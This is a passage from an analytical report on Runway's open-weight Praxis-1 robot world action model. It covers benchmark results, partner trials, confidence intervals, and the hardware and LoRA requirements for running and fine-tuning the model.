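| Pick up the can | 85.3% | 85.7% | 91.3% |
| Move one object next to another | 63.3% | 44.2% | 85.0% |
| Open or close a drawer | 87.0% | 73.0% | 71.8% |
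| Put the apple in the drawer | 18.5% | 6.5% | 50.9% |
| Average | 63.5% | 52.4% | 74.8% |

RT-1 did worse in the simulator than in reality on every task except picking up the can. The simulator can also rank two policies differently from the real tests. RT-2-X, a later Google policy, picked up the real can in 90.7% of attempts, compared with 85.3% for RT-1, but in simulation it succeeded in 78.7%, compared with 85.7% for RT-1. The real gap was only four attempts out of 75, so it is hard to be sure which policy is better at this task.

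SimplerEnv is therefore a reasonable way to tell a good policy from a poor one. But a score of 80.0% doesn't mean that Praxis-1 would succeed 80% of the time on Google's real robot, where its success rate could well be higher.

### What Praxis-1 beat

Google published RT-1 in December 2022. It has about 35 million parameters, and Praxis-1 has nearly 800 times as many. About three times a second, RT-1 takes the instruction and the six latest camera images and outputs one command. It sets each part of the command, such as how far the hand should move forward, to one of 256 levels. It doesn't predict video or plan a chunk of commands ahead.

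Runway doesn't name the tasks behind its 80.0% in the announcement, but the RT-1 figure makes them fairly easy to identify. RT-1's average over all four tasks with visual matching is

$$\frac{85.7 + 44.2 + 73.0 + 6.5}{4} \approx 52.4$$

which is exactly the number Runway quotes. Some papers leave out the apple task, and RT-1's average would then be 67.6%. With variant aggregation it would be 43.7%. So Runway almost certainly used the four-task average with visual matching, and presumably calculated Praxis-1's score in the same way.

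This means Praxis-1's success rates on the four tasks must add up to 320. Even if it put the apple in the drawer every time, it must have averaged at least 73.3% on the other three tasks, compared with 67.6% for RT-1. If it never failed those three, it still needed 20% on the apple task, about three times RT-1's rate. The improvement therefore can't come from the apple task alone, but a good part of it could. Matching CogACT's 50.9% on that task would account for 11 of the 27.6 points between Praxis-1 and RT-1.

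The 27.6-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but RT-1 is a weak baseline for a model released in late 2026. CogACT reached 74.8% two years earlier. X-VLA, the policy that Gu and colleagues compared with their own world action model, averaged a little over 80% on the same tasks in 2025 with only 0.9 billion parameters. Praxis-1 is about level with this year-old model, which is 30 times smaller. The can task also has almost no room left for improvement. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a best score of 98.7% for it with visual matching.

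However, newer models don't always beat RT-1. Wizwand's *Open/Close Drawer on SimplerEnv Google Robot setup* lists π0 at 38.3% and OpenVLA at 35.6% on the drawer task, about half of RT-1's 73.0%, although both models are far larger than RT-1.

The same list suggests that changes to the scene would lower Praxis-1's score. Twelve of the policies have results for both setups, and all twelve did worse on the drawers with variant aggregation. The score of RT-1-X, a version of RT-1 trained on data from many robots, fell from 59.7% to 29.4%, and that of a small policy called Octo-Base fell from 22.7% to 1.1%. The best four-task average that Wizwand lists for variant aggregation is 75.9%. Runway's announcement gives no variant aggregation result for Praxis-1, so it is unclear how well the fine-tuned model would perform with a different tabletop or dimmer light.

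### How new the Google robot was

According to Runway, the Google robot never appeared in Praxis-1's training data before the fine-tuning. The model had to adapt to a camera that looks down from the robot's head and to SimplerEnv's action format, which uses a small movement and rotation of the hand rather than the joint positions that RoboLab-120 uses. Its score of 80.0% is good evidence that Praxis-1 can adapt to more than one robot body.

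The adaptation is hard to judge because Runway doesn't say how much data it used for the SimplerEnv test. Google has released roughly 87,000 recordings of this robot. If Runway used them all, Praxis-1 had about two thirds as many examples as RT-1 itself, and few robot makers could supply a similar amount. The result would be remarkable if Runway used only a few hundred. It describes the adaptation to its partners' robots as "light fine-tuning", but gives no figure for this test. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway publie Praxis-1, un modèle d'action du monde à poids ouverts* (2026) points out that the 80% result follows training aimed at one particular robot, so it doesn't measure how well the model generalises without such training.

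The comparison also can't show that video pretraining was responsible, because Praxis-1 differs from RT-1 in its size, architecture and use of action chunks, any of which might help. A better test would fine-tune two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter network, one with video pretraining and one without, on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 recordings of the Google robot. If Runway is right about the head start, the gap between the two versions should be widest with 100 recordings and shrink as the robot data grows.

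### The Franka FR3 test

The real-arm result comes from Spider's Web, and Runway's November announcement doesn't mention it. A day after the Spider's Web article, Le Fil Robotique noted that Runway's demonstration videos came without real-world success rates.

The FR3 is a seven-joint research arm that succeeded the Franka Panda, which appears in the DROID recordings and in RoboLab-120. The two arms have nearly the same dimensions, so a policy that can control a Panda should need little adjustment for an FR3. This test is therefore much less informative than SimplerEnv about how the model handles new embodiments, but it does involve real friction, real camera noise and objects that can slip.

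Spider's Web describes the tasks as simple and says they included moving objects from one place to another. It is unclear where the cameras were or whether Praxis-1 was first fine-tuned on that setup. If the model had already trained on demonstrations with the same objects on the same table, some of the 88 successes could come from memorised positions. The number of successes can also depend on the scoring rule. If the gripper drops a block, picks it up again and puts it in the right place, one evaluator might count that as a success, while another might end the attempt at the drop.

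Taken alone, 88 successes in 100 attempts give a 95% interval from about 80% to 94%, by the Clopper-Pearson method that NVIDIA recommends. The lead over FLUX 3 Action is less certain. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from roughly −2 to 18 points. Praxis-1 may be much better than FLUX 3 Action at these tasks or very slightly worse. The number of attempts needed for a clearer answer is approximately

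$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

per model, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With rates of 88% and 80%, this comes to about 325 attempts for each model. That is a lot of work on hardware, which may be why tests on real robots are so often too small.

FLUX 3 Action did better in an earlier test. According to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action, un modèle d'action* (2026), Positronic Robotics ran a blind evaluation on a real arm in which FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. Le Fil IA says this confirms FLUX 3 Action's lead in simulation. The results do confirm its lead over π0.5, but a difference of one success in 30 attempts is too small to show that it outperforms Cosmos 3 Nano.

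The same model succeeded 93% of the time in one real-world test and 80% in another. The tasks probably differed, and chance may also have contributed, since the earlier test had only 30 attempts. Whatever the reason, comparing Praxis-1's 88% with the 93% doesn't show that FLUX 3 Action is better.

Blinding is a sensible precaution in such tests. If the person resetting the table knows which model comes next, they may unconsciously place the objects slightly more conveniently for the one they favour. The difference between Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action on the FR3 was only eight attempts, so even a small bias could matter. It is unclear whether that test was blind.

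### Why the real score is so much higher

At first sight it is strange that Praxis-1 succeeds 88% of the time on a real arm and only 46.2% of the time in RoboLab-120. Simulation has no worn motors or loose cables, so one might expect it to be easier. But FLUX 3 Action shows the same pattern, and so do the other two models that Positronic Robotics tested:

| Model | RoboLab-120 | Positronic Robotics, real arm | Franka FR3 |
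|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% | not tested | 88% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 93% | 80% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 36.8% | 90% | not reported |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 43% | not reported |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of this. Google reported that RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on real robots when given instructions it had seen in training, but the same policy averaged 63.5% on the real-robot versions of SimplerEnv's four tasks. A team that chooses a few simple tasks will tend to get a similarly high success rate, even if it isn't trying to make its model look good.

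Longer tasks lower the average in a predictable way. If each step works 88% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing a task with $k$ steps is

$$0.88^k$$

which gives 68% for three steps and 46% for six. That can't be the main reason here, however. More than half of RoboLab-120's tasks are in its simple group, and NVIDIA's leaderboard gives Praxis-1 only 46.9% on those.

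Choosing the right object in RoboLab-120's crowded scenes is a more likely source of trouble. Le Fil Robotique reports that Runway acknowledges weaknesses with objects that look alike, ambiguous instructions and long sequences of actions. A test of simple tasks can largely avoid these; for example, the policy can hardly pick the wrong object when there is only one block and one bowl on the table.

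Finally, the simulator may lower Praxis-1's success rate. The model learned from real footage, and rendered objects can look slightly wrong or slide out of the gripper in ways that real ones don't. This effect can be large even in a simulator designed to prevent it. RT-1 lost 19 points in SimplerEnv on moving objects next to each other. AMP1's high score on RoboLab-120 suggests that the simulator's effect there is limited, but AMP1 works very differently from a policy trained on video. Someone with an FR3 could measure the effect by rebuilding a dozen of the RoboLab-120 scenes on a real table and running the same Praxis-1 checkpoint in both.

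## Trials by Noble Machines, Standard Bots and Ultra

Runway's three launch partners ran Praxis-1 on robots meant for factories and warehouses. Success rates are public only for Noble Machines. After learning from half an hour of examples, a humanoid there put wooden planks in a container in all 15 attempts. It then cleared a messy pile of unfamiliar planks in 6 attempts out of 10. The results are encouraging for so little training, but 25 attempts are far too few to show that the robot could do the job for a whole shift. Runway's announcements show the work of Standard Bots and Ultra only in short clips.

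Runway says a single checkpoint adapted to its partners' different robots. This presumably means that all three companies fine-tuned their own copies of the same weights, not that one set of weights can run a humanoid, an industrial arm and a packing robot without further training.

### Noble Machines and the planks

Noble Machines, a startup in Sunnyvale, California, makes a humanoid called Moby for heavy and dangerous work. Oitzman (2026), in *Noble Machines exits stealth with Moby humanoid*, reports that its founders came from Apple, SpaceX, NASA and Caltech. Moby weighs about 70 kg and can lift 27 kg, compared with about 20 kg for the humanoid Figure 03, according to heise online's *Robotics startup develops universal industrial robot in under two years*. The company prefers proven parts to custom ones. Its chief executive, Wei Ding, says in A3's *Go Big, Then Go Home* (2026), a trade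 association's newsletter, that it buys its actuators off the shelf. (Moby also walks in Caterpillar work boots, because its $20 discount shoes wore out in a month.)

According to NVIDIA, whose chips and tools Noble Machines uses, Moby has a whole-body controller that keeps the robot and its load steady and a separate AI model that guides the task. In the plank trial, Noble Machines' own controller probably kept Moby upright while Praxis-1 directed the arms. Runway captioned its September clip of the robot "Bimanual manipulation", which fits this reading. The trial is therefore evidence that Praxis-1 can adapt to a humanoid's arms, but probably not that it can make a humanoid walk.

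In the first test, Moby picked up planks one at a time and placed them in the container. In the second, it faced a disordered pile of planks that it had not seen before. The scores for both tests come from Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written digest of an article in The Robot Report. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) also gives the half hour of examples and the 6 out of 10, attributing them to Runway, but it relies on the same article and so isn't independent confirmation.

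Half an hour is very little data, only 90 examples if an operator needs 20 seconds per plank, though a robot can sometimes learn one fixed task from that few without any video pretraining. ACT did so with 50 demonstrations. Moby had also lifted planks before. A photograph in Oitzman's article, published more than six months before Runway announced Praxis-1, shows the robot picking up a board from a pile. At that time, Noble Machines was already promising that its robots could learn new skills in hours.

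Comparing Praxis-1 with another model would therefore make the first test much more informative. A good candidate is NVIDIA's GR00T 1.7, an open VLA that Noble Machines already fine-tunes on demonstrations people record by steering Moby in virtual reality. Training both models on the same half hour of plank recordings and running them on the same planks would show whether Praxis-1 needs fewer examples than GR00T.

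The messy pile is a better test of Runway's idea that video teaches a robot how objects behave. Planks in a heap overlap and point in different directions, and a plank that looks free may have another resting on its far end. Runway lists clutter and many near-identical objects among the cases where policies trained only on demonstrations fail, and a heap of planks has both. A policy that had memorised only positions would probably have failed almost every time. Six successes suggest that Praxis-1 learned something more general, assuming that the half hour of examples didn't include similar heaps.

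The cause of the four failures is unclear because both the planks and their arrangement changed. Testing the new planks in a neat stack and the old ones in a heap would separate the two effects.

### How much 25 attempts can show

A robot that sometimes fails can still have a good run. If its true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 15 successes in a row is $p^{15}$. The 95% interval from the Clopper-Pearson method begins where that chance is 2.5%:

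$$p^{15} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/15} \approx 0.78$$

So a robot that fails with more than one plank in five could, with luck, have produced this perfect score. For the messy pile, the interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%, so the robot could fail most of the time or only about one time in eight.

The numbers are more useful for comparing the two tests. All four failures came from the ten attempts with the pile. If the two tests were equally hard and the four failures fell at random among the 25 attempts, the chance of this would be

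$$\frac{10}{25}\times\frac{9}{24}\times\frac{8}{23}\times\frac{7}{22} \approx 0.017$$

or about one in 60. The second test was probably harder, then, but the reason may be less interesting than it seems.

Le Fil Robotique describes Moby as emptying the pile, which suggests that a success required moving every plank in it. An attempt in the first test may have involved only one plank. If the robot handles each plank successfully with probability $q$, and the pile contains $k$ planks, its chance of clearing the pile is $q^k$. A score of 60% then corresponds to

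$$q = 0.6^{1/k}$$

which is 90% for a pile of five planks and 95% for a pile of ten. A robot that succeeds with 95% of single planks also has a 46% chance of getting 15 in a row right. The same level of skill could therefore explain both scores, with the drop coming from the length of the second task and not from the mess. To check this, one would need to know how many planks each pile contained and whether Moby could retry one that it dropped.

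Demonstrating high reliability would take much longer, because Moby would need 368 successes in a row for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 99%.

### Standard Bots and Ultra

Standard Bots makes robot arms for manufacturing and logistics. It raised $200 million in June at a valuation of $1 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Standard Bots raises $200M at $1B valuation to revolutionize AI-native industrial robotics* (2026) reported. Its arms come in three sizes and carry 7 to 30 kg, according to The Robot Report. The company teaches robots by demonstration, so a model that needs fewer demonstrations would help its customers.

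Standard Bots' engineers ran Praxis-1 on the RO1, a six-jointed arm. The image file for Runway's clip has "can-pour" in its name, so the task presumably involved pouring something from a can. Runway's announcements don't include a success rate for the RO1 or the amount of data used for fine-tuning. The clip runs at twice normal speed, as does the clip of Noble Machines' robot.

Ultra, a Brooklyn company, makes a two-armed robot called OP1 that packs online orders. The New Warehouse Podcast's *AI-Powered Warehouse Robots Redefining Order Packing* calls packing one of the most repetitive yet complex tasks in the business. The robot has to handle whatever customers buy, from rigid boxes to soft bags. Deep Tech Week's *Ultra* reports that OP1 also sorts goods, assembles kits and processes returns at existing workstations. It can lift about 4.5 kg and runs from an ordinary American power outlet,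 according to There's AI For That's *OP1*.

Praxis-1 may be fairly well suited to packing, since Le Fil Robotique reports that its training tasks included filling gift bags. But Ultra's robot appears in Runway's September announcement only in a clip captioned "Mobile base", which doesn't show how well Praxis-1 packs orders. There's An AI For That describes OP1's base as fixed, so the clip may show a different version of the robot, or one on a stand that people can move.

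Far more is public about Ultra's work with a rival model, Physical Intelligence's π0.6, the successor to π0.5. Physical Intelligence published an account by Ultra's staff of using the model. They say that all their videos show robots packing real customer orders. The robots packed 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds, with minimal human intervention, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

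Ultra had also trained a policy to pick up items on only about two hours of teleoperation, according to its launch post on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator. It therefore has at least two other methods to compare with Praxis-1, and Noble Machines can compare it with GR00T. A trial is a small commitment for these companies and doesn't mean that they plan to switch. Runway's announcements don't quote any of the three partners on how Praxis-1 compares with what they already use.

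### What a warehouse would still need to know

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* assesses robots on reliability, speed, cost and adaptation to new objects and places. It finds that robots are not yet used commercially for most industrial tasks, and warns that a robot that seems to have solved a task in a demonstration may still perform unreliably in deployment. The plank trial provides a little evidence on reliability and adaptation but none on speed or cost, since the announcement gave no cycle times or price, according to Le Fil Robotique. The publication describes the plank work as a pilot test, not a commercial deployment.

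Whether Moby is worth having could depend on its cycle time. At two minutes a plank, it would move 30 an hour, a number a person could probably move in ten minutes. At 15 seconds a plank, it would move 240 an hour and might keep up with a human worker over a full shift.

Speed also affects how often somebody has to help. Suppose a robot handles $\lambda$ items an hour, succeeds with a share $p$ of them, and corrects a share $r$ of its own failures. The average time between human interventions is then

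$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(1-p)\,(1-r)}$$

The table uses Ultra's rate with π0.6, 165 items an hour, as an example. The success rates are hypothetical except for 78%, which is the lower end of the interval for Moby's first test.

| Success rate per item | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Time between interventions if the robot never corrects itself | Time between interventions if it corrects 80% of failures |
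|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 290 | 1.7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 66 | 7 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 13 | 36 minutes | 3 hours |
| 99.9% | 1.3 | 6 hours | 30 hours |

A robot in the top row would need somebody beside it all day, which would defeat the purpose of buying it. One in the bottom row could share a supervisor with many others. For a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, learning to correct four out of five mistakes is as good as raising its success rate to 99%. Frequent replanning should let Praxis-1 try again after dropping a plank, but it won't help if the plank has fallen out of reach or jammed against the container. It is unclear how often Moby recovered from a mistake, or whether a person helped between attempts.

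Figures from Weave Robotics, another of Physical Intelligence's partners, are more useful. Weave ran π0.6 on a laundry robot at a cleaning business, where it worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon. At that rate, a person would have to control the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's own robot data to pretraining, interventions per full load of laundry fell by half and missed grasps fell by 42%. The customer's data evidently made a big difference even though the model had plenty of other training data. Runway's partners may find the same with Praxis-1, even if web video gives it a good start.

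A longer trial would also reveal problems that take time to appear. NVIDIA calls reliability the central challenge for Moby. The robot's hardware has to carry loads continuously without overheating, and its AI model has to cope with changes in lighting and in the position of objects. At two minutes each, 25 attempts would take 50 minutes, which may not be long enough for a motor to overheat or for the lighting to change much.

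Noble Machines says it expands a deployment only after demonstrating value and reliability, according to its launch statement in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Noble Machines Inc. Emerges from Stealth with First Industrial Robot Deployment* (2026). The company has brought two of its robots to a semiconductor facility to handle materials. NVIDIA's account, however, connects Moby's development with GR00T and doesn't mention Praxis-1.

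Safety may be the hardest requirement to meet. Noble Machines promises that Moby can work alongside people, according to heise online. With a full load, the robot and its cargo weigh about 97 kg. Cutting the power is a reasonable way to stop an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid may fall over, possibly onto someone nearby. Carrying a long plank adds to the danger because its far end can swing through a wide arc when the robot turns.

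Runway said in September that the partner tests would check safety as well as performance and help it close any gaps before the public release. Its November announcement reports no safety results. The plank scores apparently record only whether the planks reached the container, so an attempt could have counted as a success even if Moby had swung a plank across a walkway at head height on the way.

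## What was released and what it takes to run and adapt it

Runway released Praxis-1's trained weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. Launch partners had to arrange their trials with Runway, but since November 11 anyone has been able to run their own. Running the model at full precision takes a graphics card with about 70 GB of memory. Adapting it to a new robot also takes demonstrations from that robot and a fair amount of engineering.

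Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying Runway. A company that fine-tunes the model can keep its version private. Anyone who distributes a copy must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Runway cannot revoke the copyright licence later, which matters to a robot maker whose products may stay in service for ten years. The licence comes with no warranty, so if a robot running Praxis-1 injures someone, its maker can't count on Runway to share the cost.

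Runway doesn't list the training data or the pretraining code among the things it released. Fine-tuning requires neither, but without them outsiders can't repeat Runway's comparison of web and robot video or search the training data for scenes that resemble RoboLab-120.

### Ways to use it

The weights are on Hugging Face and the code is on GitHub. Runway also supports several other tools, which suit different users.

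LeRobot is probably the easiest place to start for a lab that already uses it, because it handles recording, training and control in one data format. For another policy, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* gives a training command with only three settings: the starting checkpoint, the dataset, and a name for the result. vLLM-Omni is server software that keeps a model loaded and answers requests from other programs, so several robots could share one computer. Runway also links to a Praxis-1 tutorial for NeMo Automodel, NVIDIA's training library. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo AutoModel Documentation*, users can go from one graphics processor to thousands by changing one configuration setting.

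Developers without a suitable card can use Reactor, a company that runs video and world models on its own network of processors. Camera images and commands then have to travel over the internet, and the delay uses up part of the roughly 0.8 seconds Praxis-1 has to deliver each plan. If the connection drops, the robot has at most 1.6 seconds of commands left. Hosted inference is therefore fine for a first trial but risky for a robot carrying something heavy.

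### Fitting 27 billion parameters on a card

The memory that the weights need is

$$M = N \times \frac{b}{8}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ the number of bits that store each one. At 16 bits, 27 billion parameters take 54 GB, or 54.6 GB with the more exact count of 27.3 billion. NVIDIA lists Praxis-1 at about 70 GB on the RoboLab leaderboard. The other 15 GB or so presumably holds the networks that convert text and images, and the intermediate results of the calculation. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the total. FLUX 3 Action needs almost as much memory with 7 billion parameters, while Cosmos3 Nano needs 40 GB with 16 billion.

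Runway says the model runs "out of the box" on five NVIDIA products. Its announcements don't give planning times for any of them, but the speed of each product's memory sets a lower limit. The processor has to read every active weight at least once in each denoising step. The last column of this table gives the time for that alone, assuming that all the weights are active:

| Hardware | Memory | Memory speed | Room for 70 GB? | Minimum time per step |
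|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 180 GB | 8,000 GB/s | yes | 7 ms |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | yes, barely | 16 ms |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | yes | 30 ms |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | no | 15 ms with 8-bit weights |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | yes | 200 ms |

The RTX 5090 can't hold the weights at 16 bits. The usual solution is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. The weights take 27.3 GB at 8 bits, leaving less than 5 GB for everything else, and 13.7 GB at 4 bits. The lost precision can make the model less accurate, and an error too small to notice in a video might still move a gripper off a handle. Judging by the 70 GB figure, Praxis-1's 46.2% on RoboLab-120 probably came from 16-bit weights, so anyone running a quantised version on a 5090 would need to measure the success rate again.

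Another option is to keep some of the weights in the computer's main memory and copy them to the card as needed. Suppose the card keeps 20 GB and fetches the remaining 34.6 GB in every step. Over a connection that carries 64 GB a second, the copying takes 0.54 seconds per step. Four steps would take more than two seconds, longer than the 1.6 seconds of motion the plan covers. A real robot would therefore keep stopping, though the delay may be acceptable for testing the software.

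Jetson Thor, the computer meant to ride on the robot, has enough memory in its 128 GB version (though not in the cheaper 64 GB one), but that memory is slow. Memory transfers alone would take at least 0.8 seconds for four denoising steps, which is all the time available. Quantising to 4 bits would cut the minimum to 0.2 seconds, and it would fall further if only some of the experts run in each step. Smooth control on Thor is therefore possible in principle, but it probably depends on quantisation or on using very few steps. For comparison, NVIDIA promotes its own 4-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Edge as small enough for Thor. A robot maker should time Praxis-1 on a Thor before designing a robot around that combination.

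### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

Training needs much more memory than running the model. The usual training algorithm, AdamW, stores several numbers for each parameter, including the direction in which to change it and running averages of earlier changes. A common setup takes 16 bytes per parameter in total, which for Praxis-1 comes to

$$27.3 \text{ billion} \times 16 \text{ bytes} \approx 437 \text{ GB}$$

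before counting intermediate results. That is more than five H100s can hold, so in practice it means a server with eight. NVIDIA used eight H100s to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model of almost the same size, even with part of the network frozen.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this cost. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is the table of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses

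$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two much smaller tables, $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a setting for the strength of the correction. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. $W$ contains 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, numbers. At rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and $B$ has 4,096 rows of 16, which makes 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% of the original.

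The correction reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers and then expands them again, so it can respond to only 16 different patterns in the input. This is often enough, because a model that can already close a gripper on a can needs only a modest adjustment for a slightly wider gripper. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

NVIDIA's *Video2World LoRA Post-training with Cosmos Nemo Assets*, a guide for a 2-billion-parameter video model, puts the share of parameters trained at about 1–2%. At 1%, Praxis-1 would have 273 million parameters to train. These would need about 4.4 GB under AdamW, on top of 54.6 GB for the frozen weights. An RTX PRO 6000 could probably run this training with small batches. The trained parameters, called an adapter, would take up about half a gigabyte, so a company with three kinds of robot could store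 the full model once and keep an adapter for each.

LoRA's main attraction is that it takes fewer computing resources than full training, but it may also work better when there is little data. For another LeRobot policy, a VLA, Hugging Face recommends LoRA for datasets with fewer than 200 demonstrations, because it usually matches or beats full training of the vision-language part. It recommends full training for larger datasets. In both cases, Hugging Face keeps the part of the network that produces actions fully trainable and calls this crucial. The advice may not apply exactly to Praxis-1, but anyone adapting the model to a robot with different joints should still check which layers the fine-tuning code trains in full. A small correction to layers built for an eight-number command may not be enough for a humanoid with 40 joints.

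### Adapting it to a new robot

A workshop that wants a seven-jointed arm to put tins in a crate must first record demonstrations. PickNik's *Train a VLA Policy* provides an example dataset of a similar size to what the workshop might need, with 360 demonstrations of an arm stacking cubes. These comprise 59,312 moments recorded ten times a second, or about 99 minutes. Each moment has three camera views and eight numbers, one for each joint and one for the gripper. PickNik generated the demonstrations with a script in a simulator. A person steering a real arm would need longer, because they would make mistakes and have to put the tins back. Noble Machines used only half an hour of examples for its planks, so a simple task may require less than 99 minutes. The workshop should move the crate and change the lighting for some of the demonstrations, since a policy can easily memorise positions.

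Next, the developer connects the robot's cameras and joints to the model's inputs. According to Hugging Face, if a robot has more or fewer cameras than a policy called VLA-JEPA uses, LeRobot automatically drops the extra views or fills in the missing ones. This prevents an error message, but if the dropped view comes from the wrist camera, the policy can no longer detect whether a tin is between the robot's fingers.

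Joint data needs the same care. The order of the joints, the units and the direction in which the gripper closes all have to match between recording and use. Most policies also rescale each number to a standard range. π0.5 does this with the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$:

$$\tilde{x} = 2\,\frac{x - q_{01}}{q_{99} - q_{01}} - 1$$

If the elbow's percentiles are 0.4 and 2.4 radians, an angle of 1.9 radians is rescaled to 0.5. The software reverses the calculation before sending a command. If it uses another robot's percentiles by mistake, say 0 and 1, 0.5 becomes 0.75 radians, and the elbow ends up 66 degrees from where it should be. Praxis-1 may rescale its numbers differently, but the same mistake can happen if it rescales them at all.

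Once training starts, there is little to do but wait. The example in Hugging Face's guide for the VLA uses batches of 32 for 10,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 2,000. That many steps would go through PickNik's dataset about five times, but would repeat half an hour of recordings at the same frame rate nearly 18 times. With so many repetitions, the policy may start to memorise the recordings, so comparing the saved checkpoints is better than automatically using the last one.

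A simple first test is to set aside some demonstrations before training and compare the policy's commands on them with the operator's. This catches a reversed gripper or a wrong unit without moving the arm. The next test is in simulation. For DreamZero, another world action model, RLinf's *DreamZero Supervised Fine-Tuning and Franka Real-World Deployment* covers data preparation, training, a simulated test, and deployment on a real Franka arm. The workshop would need a simulated copy of its own arm and crate. A generated simulator such as GWM Robotics requires less preparation, but Runway has shown only that it can rank policies. It would therefore be better for choosing among the five checkpoints than for predicting how often the best one will succeed.

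Finally, the policy runs on the real arm, slowly and with a person at the emergency stop. A program that checks each movement before the arm receives it, like PickNik's, can stop the arm from hitting the crate, but it won't protect a hand that is missing from its model of the surroundings. Moving at half speed makes no difference when handling a tin on a table, but it can make a task such as pouring go wrong. The camera images will also show slower motion than the policy saw in training. A failure at low speed may therefore disappear at full speed, and new ones may appear.

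### Why give the weights away?

One of Runway's two public arguments for open weights is that they let hardware makers run, inspect and adapt a model on their own terms. This is convincing, because a company that builds factory robots has good reason not to depend on a startup's servers, and some of its customers won't allow camera images to leave the building.

The other argument is about American leadership. In September, Runway wrote that regaining the lead in manufacturing and securing the country and its allies would take more investment in hardware and software, and a level of openness from American models that "does not currently exist for physical use cases". That is an exaggeration, since NVIDIA, an American company, had already released open models for robots, including GR00T and Cosmos 3. It is also unclear how much the release favours the United States, because a robot maker in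 Shenzhen can download Praxis-1 on the same terms as one in Ohio. Le Fil Robotique points out that European companies can adapt it too. American companies could still benefit if robot makers everywhere build on their software, but Runway doesn't make that argument.

Runway also has commercial reasons for releasing the model free, though it doesn't state them. Robot developers can already get capable models free from NVIDIA, so a newcomer would have difficulty charging for its first policy. A free model also draws attention to Runway's robotics work among engineers who know the company only for video.

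Runway criticizes open weights when selling its closed models. On its *Model licensing* page, which covers film studios, advertisers and robotics companies, it tells potential buyers, "Open weights hand you a weaker model and a to-do list." It adds that users of open-source models have to rebuild the training pipeline themselves.

Adapting Praxis-1 takes real work, such as matching up camera views and joint angles, but it comes with fine-tuning code, so users don't have to rebuild everything. A paid licence includes five things. Two of them, the weights and a training script, resemble what Runway now gives away with Praxis-1. The other three are a choice of checkpoints, delivery into the customer's own software, and help from Runway's researchers. That help could well be worth paying for if a company has no machine-learning staff.

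The open model may also be weaker than the one Runway sells. On its page, Runway offers robotics companies an annual licence to use "Runway's World Action Model" as the basis for a policy, but doesn't name the version. If it is Praxis-1, customers are paying mainly for service, and Runway's remark about weaker models is hard to reconcile with calling Praxis-1 "state-of-the-art". The remark makes sense if Runway is selling a stronger model that it has kept closed, in which case Praxis-1 serves partly to promote that model.

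### Safety and control after release

In its announcements, Runway doesn't report what the safety checks in its partner trials covered or found. Useful results would include how hard the gripper squeezes, what the robot does when a person reaches into its workspace, and how it responds to an instruction that would hurt someone. A robot maker should assume it has to run these tests itself, and it would have to repeat most of them after fine-tuning anyway.

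By publishing the weights, Runway gives up control it had over its earlier custom policies. Those ran in the cloud, so Runway could turn away customers and correct faults on its own servers. With Praxis-1, it can publish a better checkpoint but can't make anyone install it. Users who have fine-tuned the old version may be slow to switch, because an adapter trained on one set of weights may work badly with another. And if Runway has trained the model to avoid some dangerous behaviour, someone else can undo that training.

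For now, accidents seem a bigger worry than deliberate misuse. Anyone who wants to do harm with Praxis-1 needs a robot and suitable demonstrations, has to accept that the attempt may fail, and could often get the same result by steering the robot by hand. Open weights also make some accidents easier to prevent. Researchers can look for dangerous failures without Runway's permission, and a factory that has tested one checkpoint can keep using it without the risk that a supplier will change the model.

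## How rival robot models differ

Runway compares Praxis-1 with three other models. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), while NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano policy and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action are world action models (WAMs) like Praxis-1. Several research groups have compared the two approaches using the same robot data. Video pretraining seems to help most when demonstrations are scarce, but a VLA trained on a lot of robot data can match or beat a WAM.

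### What the three models learned from

π0.5 learned from robot demonstrations mixed with large-scale multimodal data, according to LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*. It generates commands by removing noise, as a WAM does, but it doesn't predict video. Anyone can download a version with about 4 billion parameters. It lacks some parts of the original system, including the one that divides a long job into subtasks, because Physical Intelligence didn't release them. Tests of the open version may therefore understate what the full system can do.

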